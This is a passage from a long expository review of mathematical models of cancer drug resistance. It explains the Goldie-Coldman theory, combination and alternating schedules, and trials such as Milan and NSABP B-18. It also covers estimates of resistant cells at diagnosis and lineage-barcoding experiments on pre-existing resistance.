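If a patient takes both drugs at once, only R3 cells survive. Zandvliet and Teske give a simple rule for how rare they are: if one cell in a is resistant to the first drug and one in b to the second, one in a × b is resistant to both. The rule applies to shares of cells, which are larger than mutation rates because resistant cells multiply as the tumor grows. *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy* gives a formula that allows for this growth. If no cell dies, and each drug has its own resistance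 mutation with rate u, the chance that a tumor contains no R3 cell is approximately

P ≈ e^(−2u²N ln N).

The factor of 2 is there because a cell can acquire the two mutations in either order. The factor ln N arises because, as the R1 and R2 clones grow, they provide more cells in which the second mutation can occur. The table again uses one in a million for u.

| Cells | Approximate volume | Chance of no cell resistant to one given drug | Chance of no cell resistant to both drugs |
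|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 0.1 mm³ | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 10^6 | 1 mm³ | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 10^7 | 10 mm³ | 0.005% | over 99.9% |
| 10^9 | 1 ml | practically zero | 96% |
| 10^10 | 10 ml | practically zero | 63% |
| 10^11 | 100 ml | practically zero | 0.6% |

The second drug moves the steep part of the curve from about a million cells to about 20 billion. *In Silico Modelling of Treatment-Induced Tumour Cell Kill* (Marcu and Harriss-Phillips, 2012) puts clinical tumors at up to 10^8 to 10^10 cells. In the model, two drugs given together can therefore cure most of these tumors, while one drug can cure almost none.

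Cross-resistance, in which one mutation protects a cell against both drugs, removes much of this advantage. If such a mutation occurs at rate v, the chance that no cell has it is about e^(−vN), the same formula as for a single drug. If v is one in a billion, a thousandth of u, the chance that no cell in a billion-cell tumor can survive both drugs falls from 96% to 35%. Zandvliet and Teske write that resistance usually extends to several chemically unrelated drugs, for example because the cell makes more of a pump that expels many of them.

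Doctors were combining drugs before the model existed. Strobl, Gallaher and colleagues (2023) recount in *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support* that a four-drug combination produced the first long remissions in childhood leukemia, and some cures, in the 1960s. The combination's designers wanted to kill as many cells as possible. Keating and colleagues therefore regard the model's clinical proposals as justifications for existing practice. The success of combinations is consistent with the model but is weak evidence for it, because a theory that ignores resistance also supports using them.

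### Why alternate the drugs

Two drugs are often too toxic to give together at full dose, so Coldman and Goldie asked how to schedule them. They assumed that each course kills a fixed fraction of the cells sensitive to it, as in Howard Skipper's experiments on mouse tumors. Between courses, the surviving cells divide and some mutate.

A hypothetical tumor has 1,000 R1 cells and 1,000 R2 cells. Each course kills 90% of the cells sensitive to it, and all surviving cells double once before the next course. If the patient receives three courses of T1 and then three of T2, the R1 cells multiply to 8,000 before the first dose of T2. If the drugs alternate, the R1 cells never exceed 2,000. Both schedules leave 64 cells of each kind after the regrowth that follows the sixth course. But R1 and R2 cells divide about 8,200 times in total on the first schedule and about 2,300 times on the second. Each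 of these divisions can produce a doubly resistant cell, so alternating the drugs reduces that risk by about 70%.

No schedule of these two drugs can eliminate a doubly resistant (R3) cell that existed before the first dose. Alternating the drugs guards against double resistance that arises by chance during treatment, which is neither pre-existing nor therapy-induced. How much alternating can help depends on how often relapse comes from R3 cells that arise this way rather than from R3 cells that were already present.

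The mathematical case for alternating two drugs also requires that they be equally effective, with the same mutation rates and kill fractions. Coldman and Goldie report that under that condition, alternation minimizes the expected number of tumor cells. Badri and Leder describe a related result in which, under similar symmetry assumptions, alternation maximizes the chance that no doubly resistant cell has arisen. Neither result identifies the schedule most likely to cure the patient, which in general depends on the mutation rates and kill fractions. Strobl and colleagues omit the condition of equal effectiveness when they write that Goldie and Coldman proved that rapid alternation maximizes the chance of cure.

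Real drugs are seldom equally effective. In 1984 Roger Day dropped the assumption that they are and found, using computer calculations, that some schedules did better than strict alternation. He proposed the rule "worst drug first". The reasoning is that only the weaker drug can kill cells that resist the stronger one, and it needs more courses to kill them, so it should be started while those cells are few.

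### The Milan trial

In the early 1980s, Gianni Bonadonna and his colleagues in Milan began a randomized trial comparing alternating with sequential chemotherapy in women whose breast cancer had spread to more than three lymph nodes in the armpit. After surgery, every woman was to receive four courses of doxorubicin and eight of CMF (cyclophosphamide, methotrexate and fluorouracil), with one course every three weeks. One group received all four courses of doxorubicin and then all eight of CMF. The other group received two courses of CMF followed by one of doxorubicin, repeated four times.

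The alternating group did worse in the ten-year results for 403 women reported in *Sequential or alternating doxorubicin and CMF regimens in breast cancer*. In the sequential group, 42% were alive without a relapse, compared with 28% in the alternating group, and overall survival was 58% versus 44%. The median time without relapse was 86 months with the sequential regimen and 46 with the alternating one, according to Oncology News International's *Sequential Chemotherapy Proves Better Than Alternating Regimen in Node-Positive Breast Cancer*. The difference persisted after a median follow-up of 210 months, when the risk of relapse was 32% lower and the risk of death 26% lower with the sequential regimen, according to *Clinical relevance of different sequencing of doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide, methotrexate, and Fluorouracil* (2004).

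In the alternating group, 38% of the women had cancer in more than ten lymph nodes, compared with 29% in the sequential group. This imbalance cannot explain the whole 14-point difference in relapse-free survival. Even if every woman with more than ten affected nodes had relapsed and no other woman had, it would have produced only a nine-point difference.

Two other breast cancer trials compared an alternating regimen with conventional chemotherapy, and neither supports alternation. *Less efficacy with alternating regimen as adjuvant chemotherapy* (Albera, 1997) reports on 589 women whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. In those with one to three affected nodes, alternating CMF with a combination containing epirubicin, a close relative of doxorubicin, gave no better results than a single regimen. *CMF vs alternating CMF/EV in the adjuvant treatment of operable breast cancer* reports on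 a trial in Naples, where 115 women received CMF alone and 105 received CMF alternating with a second combination. Survival did not differ significantly (P = 0.58), but 41% of the women on the alternating regimen had nerve damage, compared with none on CMF alone.

The best result for alternating drug combinations came from advanced Hodgkin lymphoma, in which patients did better on MOPP alternated with ABVD than on MOPP alone. Only the alternating group received ABVD, so the benefit may have come from its drugs rather than from the alternation.

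### Replies in defense of the model

Cross-resistance between doxorubicin and CMF is at best a partial reply. It could make the two schedules equally good but could not make alternation worse, because cells that resist both treatments survive in either order. Cross-resistance is biologically plausible because, as Zandvliet and Teske note, cells can use the same detoxifying molecule, glutathione, against doxorubicin and many drugs of cyclophosphamide's class. Bonadonna, however, described the two treatments as "known non-cross-resistant combinations".

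Another reply is that the proof assumed equal drugs, and doxorubicin and CMF are not equal. This is a fair objection to treating the trial as a test of the proof, especially as the alternating group received two courses of CMF for each course of doxorubicin. But Day's rule for unequal drugs does not obviously predict the result either. If doxorubicin was the stronger treatment, the rule would have put CMF first, but the group that did better began with doxorubicin.

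The Milan researchers gave CMF first in a companion trial, in women with one to three affected nodes. They received either twelve courses of CMF, or eight of CMF followed by four of doxorubicin. The risks of relapse and death were almost the same in both groups, with hazard ratios of 1.06 and 1.03. In the model, adding doxorubicin should eliminate cells that resist only CMF, so the result suggests that such cells caused few of the relapses, or that doxorubicin came too late to clear them. The women in the two trials had different prognoses, so comparing the trials does not show which order is better.

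Bonadonna's own explanation was dose intensity, the amount of drug given per unit of time. Each course of doxorubicin was 75 mg per square meter of body surface. The sequential group received it every three weeks and the alternating group every nine, although the planned total dose was the same in both groups.

In the model, spacing out the only effective drug can allow a clone to survive when the same number of consecutive doses might eliminate it. Suppose a clone of 1,000 cells resists CMF but not doxorubicin, and again that each course kills 90% of sensitive cells and survivors double every three weeks. On the sequential schedule, the fourth course of doxorubicin leaves an average of 0.8 cells, so the clone has a good chance of dying out. On the alternating schedule, the clone grows eightfold between courses of doxorubicin, so it never falls below about 200 cells and survives the treatment.

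This reply is the best because it explains why alternation did worse. It keeps the model's equations but no longer supports alternation as general advice, since the best schedule depends on how much each drug kills and how fast each clone grows. In a passage that Keating and colleagues quote, Goldie conceded that the theory "makes no statement about specific drugs, combinations, toxicity". In *Drug resistance in cancer* (2001), he described designing effective, rational treatment programs as "difficult in the extreme".

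A competing model predicted the Milan result more directly. In 1977 Larry Norton and Richard Simon assumed that all tumor cells are equally capable of responding to a drug, but that the fraction dividing changes with the size of the tumor. They concluded that the small population left late in treatment needs the most intensive therapy, and that doctors should give drugs in sequence so they can give each as intensively as possible. Strobl and colleagues cite a later trial as support for intensive therapy. In that trial, giving chemotherapy every two weeks instead of every three reduced the yearly probability of recurrence by 26% and of death by 31%. This result does not favor one model over the other, because shorter intervals also leave resistant cells less time to arise and multiply.

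### Chemotherapy before surgery

The advice to treat early led the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project, a North American research group, to begin a trial called B-18 in 1988. Its main purpose, according to *Preoperative chemotherapy in patients with operable breast cancer* (2001), was to find out whether four cycles of doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide improve survival when women receive them before surgery instead of after it. If deposits outside the breast are still growing, and some are close to the size at which resistance appears, starting earlier should cure more women.

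*Preoperative chemotherapy* (2008) compares 751 women assigned to chemotherapy before surgery with 742 assigned to it afterward, and reports no significant difference in disease-free or overall survival. Among women under 50, the risk of death was 19% lower with chemotherapy before surgery, but this subgroup result was not quite significant (P = 0.06). The clearer benefit was that more women could keep the breast, as described by an investigator quoted in CancerNetwork's *Preop Chemotherapy May Have Advantages in Primary Breast Cancer*.

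Whether this counts against the model depends on how large an effect the model predicts. Suppose that waiting for surgery delays chemotherapy by a month and that hidden deposits double every two months, so that they grow by half a doubling during the delay. If every woman's deposits were at the critical size, up to 13 in 100 women would lose their chance of cure, and a trial of this size would very probably have detected that. But if the sizes are spread evenly over 20 doublings, from a thousand cells to a billion, the delay would change the outcome for only about one woman in 40, or 2.5%. With some 750 women in each group, chance alone commonly produces differences that large. B-18 is therefore evidence that few women were near the threshold when treatment began, but it is only weak evidence on whether the threshold exists.

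The same applies to studies of how long women wait for chemotherapy after surgery. Early studies linked longer delays to earlier progression, but larger ones have since weakened that evidence. Strobl and colleagues conclude that resistance evolves in a more complex way than the model assumes. That may be true, but the model also predicts that a few weeks' delay will have a small effect when tumors vary widely in size.

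A second trial, B-27, added docetaxel, a drug that works differently from the other two. When women received it before surgery, the proportion with no remaining cancer in the surgical specimen rose from 13% to 26%, but neither disease-free nor overall survival improved significantly. The model is consistent with this result because a drug can shrink a tumor by killing sensitive cells, but cure depends on whether any resistant cells remain. Women whose tumors disappeared lived longer in both trials, but their tumors may have had fewer resistant cells to begin with, so this does not show that increasing the number of complete responses will lead to more cures.

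More recent models keep the argument about size but time the second drug differently. In "two-strike" therapy, a first treatment shrinks the tumor and a second follows while few cells remain, before those that resisted the first can multiply. In simulations from *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer*, a well-timed second treatment was very likely to eliminate tumors that started with 10,000 to 10 million cells. For tumors that started with more than 100 million, the chance never exceeded 40%. Raising the mutation rate during treatment also reduced the chance of success, even when the tumor started with the same share of resistant cells.

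## How many resistant cells a tumor holds at diagnosis

In many tumors, cells die almost as fast as they divide, although Goldie and Coldman assumed that no tumor cell dies before treatment. *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy* gives figures for melanoma. The cells divide about once a week, so without deaths their number would grow by about 14% a day. Yet 21 lesions that doctors measured twice before treatment grew by only about 1% a day, which implies about 13 deaths for every 14 divisions. A tumor with this much cell death needs many more divisions to reach a given size, and each division can produce a resistant cell.

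### Adding cell death

Iwasa, Nowak and Michor (2006), in *Evolution of resistance during clonal expansion*, calculated the chance that a tumor with cell death contains at least one resistant cell:

P = 1 − exp(−uM(l/d)ln(l/(l − d))).

Here l is the cell division rate, d is the cell death rate, M is the number of cells at diagnosis, and u is the chance of mutation to resistance per division. If no cells die, the exponent is uM, as in the original size formula. The factor (l/d)ln(l/(l − d)) combines two opposite effects of cell death. Tomasetti (2010) derives them step by step in *Mathematical Modeling of Drug Resistance and Cancer Stem Cells Dynamics*.

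- Death makes mutations more numerous. The tumor needs an average of l/(l − d) divisions to grow by one cell, so by the time it has M cells, about uMl/(l − d) mutations have occurred.
- Death also eliminates many of the mutants' clones. If a mutation occurs when the tumor has x cells, the chance that its clone still exists at size M is (1 − d/l)/(1 − (d/l)(x/M)). This is about 1 − d/l for an early mutation and almost 1 for a mutation just before diagnosis.

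Averaging the second expression over all sizes up to M and multiplying by the number of mutations gives the exponent.

| Deaths per division (d/l) | Expected mutations | Share of mutant clones still alive at diagnosis | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | uM | 100% | uM |
| 0.5 | 2uM | 69% | 1.4uM |
| 0.9 | 10uM | 26% | 2.6uM |
| 0.99 | 100uM | 5% | 4.7uM |

Raising d/l from 0.5 to 0.9 produces five times as many mutations, but the exponent rises only from 1.4uM to 2.6uM because most of the additional clones die out. *A numerical approach for a discrete Markov model for progressing drug resistance* gets the same results as the formula from a separate calculation. For a tumor of 10,000 cells and a mutation rate of one in 100,000, it reports a 12.9% chance of resistance at one death per two divisions and 15.2% at two deaths per three. Durrett and Moseley (2009) derived the formula differently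 in *Evolution of resistance and progression to disease during clonal expansion of cancer*. They noted that the original proof treats some correlated quantities as independent, apparently without significant error.

Many of the clones present at diagnosis are recent and would soon die out by chance, even if the drug had no effect on them, so the melanoma model also gives a separate count of only the clones that will last. The chance that no such clone arose before treatment is e^(−uM), whatever the death rate. Ignoring cell death, as Goldie and Coldman did, therefore makes little difference to the chance of cure if resistant cells divide and die at the same rates with the drug as without it.

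Cell death makes more difference to the number of resistant cells. The expected number is about (uM/s)ln(sM), where s = 1 − d/l. Suppose that 50 different mutations can each cause resistance, as the melanoma model assumes, and that each occurs once per billion divisions. A tumor of a billion cells would then have an average of about 1,000 resistant cells if none died, and about 12,700 at the melanoma rates of division and death. A few "jackpot" tumors with many more resistant cells raise the average, so most tumors have fewer than the average.

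### The estimate for gastrointestinal stromal tumors

Gastrointestinal stromal tumors grow in the muscle wall of the gut, usually because of a mutation that keeps one of two growth-signal receptors, KIT or PDGFR-α, switched on. The drug imatinib blocks these receptors, and most patients respond, but at least half have resistant tumors after two years of treatment, and more than 80% after seven. Imatinib works for much longer in chronic myeloid leukemia, where an estimated 93% of patients are free from progression at six years. *Why tyrosine kinase inhibitor resistance is common in advanced gastrointestinal stromal tumors* (Tomasetti, Demetri and Parmigiani, 2013) examines whether the size of the tumors at diagnosis could explain the difference.

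They assumed ten possible resistance mutations and a mutation rate of 10^−9 per base per division, the low end of estimates that run up to 10^−8, so u is 10^−8. They took a cubic centimeter of tumor to contain half a billion cancer cells. Like Coldman and Goldie in 1986, they counted only the stem cells, which they put at 0.62% of the total, or 3.1 million per cubic centimeter. They also assumed that no stem cell dies, which reduces the formula to 1 − e^(−uM).

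A tumor 2 cm across has a volume of 4.2 cubic centimeters and contains 13 million stem cells. The mutation rate multiplied by the number of stem cells, uM, is then 0.13, and the chance of at least one resistant cell is 12%. At 6 cm, the tumor has 350 million stem cells, uM is 3.5 and the chance is 97%. In a trial of imatinib with 147 patients, three-quarters had tumors larger than 7 cm, and only about 20% of patients were still free from progression after five and a half years. Tomasetti and colleagues concluded that the mutations responsible for relapse are generally already present when doctors detect the disease.

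They describe their figures as lower bounds because they chose most assumptions to make resistance less likely. For example, they assumed that every stem cell division produces two stem cells. If nine divisions in ten instead produced one stem cell and one cell of limited lifespan, the tumor would need more divisions to reach the same size, and by Tomasetti's earlier formula, the exponent would be 5.5 times as large. But the mutation rate they used may be too high. At the normal rate given by Beerenwinkel and colleagues, which is ten times lower, the chance that a 6 cm tumor contains resistant cells would be 30% instead of 97%. The calculation suggests that pre-existing resistance is likely in large tumors, but the percentages are less certain than "lower bound" implies.

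The trial results fit the estimate but do not confirm that the resistant cells existed before treatment, because mutations also arise by chance during treatment. In the melanoma model, if a drug kills cells without slowing their division, the ratio of lasting clones that arise during treatment to those that arose before it equals the tumor's earlier growth rate divided by its rate of shrinkage. In 20 patients taking vemurafenib, which blocks a mutated growth-signal protein, 68 melanoma lesions shrank by a median of 3% a day after growing by about 1% a day. At those rates, one new lasting clone would arise during treatment for every three that already existed. In lesions that shrink by only 1% a day, the numbers would be equal.

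Tomasetti and colleagues also point out that patients with smaller tumors do better on imatinib, as their estimate predicts. However, a larger tumor has proportionally more opportunities for mutation both before and during treatment, so the difference in outcomes does not show when the resistant cells arose.

### Eleven mutations in chronic myeloid leukemia

Chronic myeloid leukemia depends on BCR-ABL, an abnormal enzyme made from two fused genes. Imatinib blocks the enzyme, but a single mutation can prevent this. The mutation T315I, for instance, replaces the amino acid threonine (T) at position 315 with isoleucine (I). In *Fitness Conferred by BCR-ABL Kinase Domain Mutations Determines the Risk of Pre-Existing*, Leder, Foo and colleagues (2011) modeled eleven such mutations, using the growth rates of mutant cells in the laboratory without any drug. They assumed that all eleven arise equally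 often.

A mutation's growth rate then determines how many cells carry it at diagnosis. Let r be the net growth rate (divisions minus deaths) of ordinary leukemic stem cells and q that of the mutant cells. Ordinary cells keep producing new mutants, and each mutant founds a clone that grows at rate q. After time t, the expected number of cells with the mutation is

ul(e^(qt) − e^(rt))/(q − r).

Leder and colleagues expected the leukemia to be diagnosed six to seven years after it begins. The third column of the table gives the formula's results at 6.5 years, assuming that ordinary stem cells grow by 0.5% a day and that mutants grow faster or slower than ordinary cells by the same percentage as in the laboratory.

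| Mutation | Growth compared with ordinary BCR-ABL cells | Expected cells at diagnosis, relative to a mutation that does not affect growth | Drugs resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| T315I | 17% faster | 3.2 | Imatinib, dasatinib, nilotinib |
| E255K | 10% faster | 1.9 | Imatinib |
| F317L | 19% slower | 0.4 | Imatinib, dasatinib |
| L248R | 38% slower | 0.2 | Imatinib, dasatinib |

The average number of T315I cells is thus about eight times the number of F317L cells, but a patient is no more likely to have T315I at diagnosis than any of the other mutations. Most clones present at diagnosis arose shortly before it, so differences in growth have had little time to affect whether a clone exists and matter mainly for the few older clones. In 100,000 simulations, T315I clones of 100 to 500 cells appeared in about 2% of runs and F317L clones of that size in 0.5%. Leder and colleagues suggest that larger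 clones make T315I seem more common than it is. T315I also resists all three drugs in the model, so switching between them does not remove it.

The model implies that pre-existing resistance is uncommon when the leukemia is diagnosed early. With 100,000 leukemic stem cells, 90–95% of patients have no cell with any of the modeled imatinib-resistance mutations. With 250,000, that share falls below 80%. Tomasetti and colleagues estimate that a 6 cm stromal tumor has about 350 million stem cells, which would explain why imatinib fails much more often in these tumors than in the leukemia.

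These percentages depend on the mutation rate, which Leder and colleagues set high because some measured rates in malignant cells are up to 1,000 times normal. If the true rate were a hundred times lower, only about one patient in a thousand would have resistant cells at the smaller leukemia size. When they added random errors of up to 20% to the mutants' growth rates, the chance that a patient has resistant cells changed by less than one percentage point. This result does not test the prediction that T315I forms the largest clones, and an error of 20% could remove that mutant's whole growth advantage.

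### Resistant cells found before treatment

Researchers have found resistance mutations in samples from untreated patients. In lung cancers that depend on mutated EGFR, the most common cause of resistance to gefitinib and erlotinib is T790M, a second mutation in the same gene. *Multidimensional tumor heterogeneity and its role in therapeutic resistance*, a review from March 2026, reports that very sensitive tests detect T790M in 0.01–1% of copies of the gene in untreated tumors. It also reports that T315I has been found at low levels at diagnosis in chronic myeloid leukemia and is strongly associated with imatinib resistance.

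Other lung cancers relapse with extra copies of MET, the gene for a different growth-signal receptor. *Deciphering intratumor heterogeneity and temporal acquisition of driver events to refine precision* describes patients in whom fewer than 1% of cells had the extra copies before treatment with an EGFR inhibitor. It is less clear whether these cells were already resistant. According to *Tumor heterogeneity as a driver of drug resistance and its implications for*, they resisted gefitinib when a growth factor called HGF activated the MET receptor. In acute lymphoblastic leukemia, the cells that caused relapse after chemotherapy were also a minority at diagnosis.

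Some of these clones are large. *On the patterns of genetic intra-tumor heterogeneity before and after treatment* (Stein and Werner, 2025) shows that in a growing tumor the number of mutations shared by exactly k cells falls roughly as 1/k². The expected number of resistant clones that each make up at least a share f of the tumor is therefore about u/(f(1 − d/l)), regardless of the tumor's size. With the melanoma rates and 50 possible mutations, only one tumor in 140 would have a resistant clone as large as 0.01% of its cells. For a single mutation, such as T790M, only one tumor in 7,000 would.

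If T790M really is present at such levels in more than a tiny minority of untreated lung cancers, the simple model underestimates its frequency. The mutation rate may be higher than the model assumes, or the mutation may help cells grow even without the drug. Some positive results may also be errors, since at 0.01% a test has to distinguish real mutations from mistakes made while copying and reading the DNA.

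*Clonal replacement and heterogeneity in breast tumors treated with neoadjuvant HER2-targeted therapy* found a similar discrepancy in two patients whose tumors changed composition during treatment before surgery. Calculating backward from the size of the new clones, the researchers estimated that these clones had made up 0.02–12.5% of the cells before treatment, whereas models of other cancers had predicted about one resistant cell in a million. In one patient, about 5% of cells in the first biopsy already carried some of the new clone's mutations. Because they carried only some, these cells could have been ancestors of the resistant clone that were not yet resistant themselves.

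It also matters whether a sample was taken before any treatment or only before the latest one. Rociletinib is designed to kill lung cancer cells with T790M after an earlier EGFR inhibitor has failed. When rociletinib also failed, 6 of 13 tumors no longer had T790M, which *Cancer Evolution and the Limits of Predictability in Precision Cancer Medicine* attributes to clones that existed before rociletinib. The patients had already taken another drug, so this is not evidence about the untreated tumor.

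### KRAS mutations in the blood

The evidence from colorectal cancer is partly indirect. Diaz and colleagues saw mutant KRAS appear in 9 of 24 patients on panitumumab. In a separate group of 27 patients, *Epidermal growth factor receptor mutation mediates cross-resistance to panitumumab and cetuximab in* found that about a third acquired mutations in KRAS or the closely related gene NRAS. The blood tests show only that the KRAS mutations became detectable during therapy, although ecancer's *Mutations in KRAS lead to acquired resistance to anti-EGFR therapy in colorectal* describes them as arising then.

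The argument for an earlier origin depends on how fast a clone can grow. Suppose that a blood test can detect a clone once it has ten million cells, which takes about 23 doublings from a single cell. A clone that began on the first day of treatment would have to double every seven days to be detectable after five and a half months. At the 1% daily growth measured in melanoma, doubling takes 69 days, and the clone would already have had about two million cells at the first dose. Colorectal tumors may grow faster than this, and resistant cells may speed up once the drug has killed the cells around them. Either would lower the estimate of two million.

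Three of the nine patients had more than one KRAS mutation. This fits Stein and Werner's finding that even the largest resistant clone usually contains less than half of the resistant cells, but the mutations could also have arisen during treatment.

Samples from before treatment provide more direct support. *Acquired RAS or EGFR mutations and duration of response to EGFR blockade* reports KRAS or NRAS mutations in a minority of cells in colorectal tumors not yet exposed to an EGFR antibody. Resistance mutations affecting the part of EGFR outside the cell were not detectable in these early samples. They appeared in the blood during treatment, later than the RAS mutations and more often in patients with longer responses. They may have arisen during treatment, or they may have been present at first in too few cells to detect.

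### Why a negative test proves little

Doctors rarely find secondary mutations in stromal tumors at diagnosis, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that treatment causes the mutations. Tomasetti and colleagues replied that resistant cells could be present but too rare for the usual method, Sanger sequencing, to detect. Sanger sequencing averages the signal from all the DNA in a sample and generally misses a mutation present in fewer than about one copy in ten. Tomasetti and colleagues estimate that if a 2 cm tumor contains any resistant cells, they make up only about one in a hundred million of its cells.

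Even a test that can detect a mutation in 0.01% of gene copies would miss one resistant cell in a hundred million. A resistance mutation usually affects one of a cell's two copies of the gene, so only one copy in 200 million would be mutant, which is 20,000 times below the detection limit.

The estimate of one in a hundred million may be too low because it counts only the resistant stem cells, about 17 among two billion tumor cells, and not their non-stem descendants, which carry the same mutation. If the resistant clone contains the usual proportion of stem cells, about one tumor cell in 700,000 has the mutation, which is still about 150 times too rare for the test to detect.

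More sensitive sequencing would not solve the problem, because the sample may contain no resistant cells. A microgram of DNA comes from about 150,000 cells. If one cell in 100 million is resistant, such a sample has about a 0.15% chance of including at least one resistant cell, and at one in 700,000 the chance is only about 20%. A 95% chance at the lower frequency would require DNA from 300 million cancer cells, or about a seventh of the 2 cm tumor. These figures assume that resistant cells are spread evenly through the tumor, but cells of one clone often lie close together, so a biopsy from the wrong place could miss them all.

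## Lineage barcodes and which cell families survive

Researchers can use lineage barcoding to detect pre-existing resistance without finding a resistant cell before treatment. They insert a different DNA sequence, called a barcode, into each of thousands or millions of tumor cells. Each cell's descendants inherit its barcode, which identifies them as a clone, here called a family. After the families have multiplied, the researchers divide the cells among several flasks and treat every flask with the same drug. If the same families come to dominate all the flasks, their cells probably had an inherited advantage before treatment began.

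Early mutations should make the flasks in a barcoding experiment alike, because the flasks receive relatives from the same families. In Luria's fluctuation test, such mutations made the counts differ between cultures, which had grown separately.

### From barcode library to sequencing

The experimenter starts with a library, a mixture of viruses that each carry a short stretch of random DNA as a barcode. A barcode of N bases has 4^N possible sequences, or about a trillion for 20 bases, according to *Mechanisms of Acquired Resistance and Tolerance to EGFR Targeted Therapy*. Actual libraries are smaller. The widely used ClonTracer library has about 70 million barcodes, according to SciCrunch's database entry *Addgene 67267*. If a million cells each receive one of 70 million equally common barcodes at random, only about 1.4% of the cells share a barcode with another cell.

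The viruses are lentiviruses, which insert their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect. To give most labeled cells only one barcode, the experimenter adds so little virus that most cells receive none. If the average is 0.1 viruses per cell and the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, 90.5% of cells receive no barcode, 9% receive one and 0.5% receive more than one. The virus carries a gene that protects cells from an antibiotic, which the experimenter uses to kill the unlabeled cells. About 5% of the remaining cells then have more than one barcode, compared with 14% at an average of 0.3 viruses per cell. *Advancements in prospective single-cell lineage barcoding and their applications in research* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists cancer studies with averages from 0.02 to about 0.5.

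The labeled cells then multiply so that each family has enough members to be divided among several flasks. If each family has 64 cells and there are four flasks, each flask receives about 16 cells from each family. The experimenter keeps a sample to record how common each barcode was at the start, treats some flasks with the drug and gives others only the solvent. After days or weeks, the experimenter extracts DNA from the surviving cells, makes many copies of the barcode region and sequences them. The share of copies with a given barcode estimates that family's share of the cells.

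### How much overlap chance would produce

Suppose that an experiment has 10,000 families of equal size, and that 100 families survive in each flask. If they survive at random, each survivor in one flask has a 1% chance of also surviving in another, so two flasks share an average of one barcode. With B families and k survivors per flask, the expected number of barcodes that survive in all n flasks is

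B(k/B)^n.

For three flasks this gives 0.01, so a barcode that survives in all three would be surprising. If survival instead depends entirely on inherited resistance, and every resistant family has enough cells in every flask, the flasks share nearly all of their 100 barcodes.

Real results usually fall between these extremes. Several features of the experiment can raise or lower the overlap, so an overlap of 50 barcodes does not necessarily mean that half the resistance was pre-existing and half was therapy-induced.

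### What raises or lowers the overlap

A large cell family can survive in every flask simply because it has many cells. Suppose every cell has a 1-in-10,000 chance of surviving treatment by luck. A family with 100 cells in each flask would survive in about 1% of flasks, while a family with 50,000 cells in each would survive in more than 99%. The large family's barcode would recur across flasks even though its cells are no more resistant than any others. Experimenters therefore compare each barcode's final share with its share at the start and in untreated flasks.

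*Pre-existing cell states predict resistance to multiple treatments* (Schaff, White et al., 2026) found that how strongly a melanoma cell family's size before treatment predicted its size afterward depended on the treatment. The correlation was only 0.07 for trametinib and 0.11 for dabrafenib, two drugs that block growth signals. In acidic medium it was 0.71, so size before treatment accounted for about half of the variation in size afterward.

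A mutation that occurs after barcoding has the opposite effect, because it makes only part of a family resistant. Suppose that a family grows from one labeled cell to 64 cells, and that one cell becomes resistant along the way. The experimenter then divides the family at random among four flasks. If n of its cells are resistant, the chance that all four flasks receive at least one is

1 − 4(3/4)^n + 6(1/2)^n − 4(1/4)^n.

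| Family size when one cell becomes resistant | Resistant cells when the family is divided | Chance that they reach all four flasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | practically 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 96% |
| 8 | 8 | 62% |
| 16 | 4 | 9% |
| 32 | 2 | 0% |
| 64 | 1 | 0% |

Late mutations are the most common because the family has more cells by then. About three-quarters of the mutations during this growth leave only one or two resistant cells, so their barcode can become enriched in one or two flasks at most, even though the resistance existed before the first dose. The same problem affects fully resistant families that are still small when the experimenter splits them among flasks.

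A barcode enriched in only one flask is weak evidence that resistance arose during treatment. *Identification of collateral sensitivity and evolutionary landscape of chemotherapy-induced drug resistance* describes such barcodes as only potential cases of new resistance. It reports 68, 48 and 62 pre-existing barcodes in three colorectal cancer cell cultures that had become resistant to the chemotherapy drug capecitabine. The counts differ, so some families classed as pre-existing were not enriched in all three cultures.

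Barcoding can also make a family resistant. Feldman, Tsai and colleagues (2020) warn in *CloneSifter* that the virus inserts the barcode at a partly random place in the cell's DNA, where it can disrupt a gene or increase its activity. If this protects the cell from the drug, the family will survive in every flask even though the experiment caused its resistance.

The number of surviving barcodes also does not show how many times resistance arose. If a thousand cells have already inherited the same resistance mutation when the experimenter adds the barcoding virus, a thousand different barcodes may survive, even though all those cells belong to one clone whose common ancestor lived before the experiment.

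### ClonTracer and erlotinib

Bhang, Ruddy and colleagues (2015) introduced the ClonTracer library in *Studying clonal dynamics in response to cancer therapy using high-complexity barcoding*. They used 30-base barcodes to label about a million cells of HCC827, a lung cancer line with mutated EGFR. After the families had multiplied, the team treated eight replicate cultures with the EGFR inhibitor erlotinib until resistant cells grew out of each. Hansel, Thorson and colleagues (2015), in *Molecular pathology selected abstracts*, report that 90% of the barcodes whose share had risen appeared in more than one culture, and 40% in all eight.

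The resistant families made up about 0.05% of the original population, or roughly 500 of the million barcodes. If a random 500 barcodes had survived in each culture, any two cultures would have shared an average of 0.25 barcodes, and almost none would have survived in all eight. In Bhang and colleagues' mathematical model of the resistant cells' growth, new mutations during treatment could not account for the results. Hansel and colleagues note that mutation tests generally miss groups smaller than 0.1% of cells, so testing before treatment would probably have missed these families.

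The other 10% of barcodes that became enriched did so in only one culture. They may mark cells that became resistant during treatment, but mutations that arose shortly before the cultures were split, or uneven splitting of small families, would give the same result. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that most of the enriched families had an inherited advantage before treatment, but it doesn't show that all of them did.

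Bhang and colleagues next combined erlotinib with crizotinib, which blocks the growth-signal receptor MET. Only five barcodes were enriched under both drugs, about a hundredth as many as under erlotinib alone. The cells that grew out under erlotinib alone had extra copies of the MET gene, while those that grew out under both drugs did not. Most of the families that could survive erlotinib apparently depended on MET, and crizotinib eliminated them.

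*MET amplification and epithelial-to-mesenchymal transition exist as parallel resistance mechanisms*, another study of the same line, gives an example of a second mechanism. It describes 14 subclones, each grown from a single cell of an erlotinib-resistant HCC827 population. Six had extra copies of MET and were sensitive to crizotinib. The other eight lacked the extra copies but were just as resistant to erlotinib. They had undergone epithelial-to-mesenchymal transition, a change in which cells lose many of their attachments to neighboring cells and become more mobile. Because the subclones came from a population that had already regrown under the drug, all eight could have descended from one surviving cell. Their number can therefore be consistent with the five barcodes that remained in the ClonTracer experiment.

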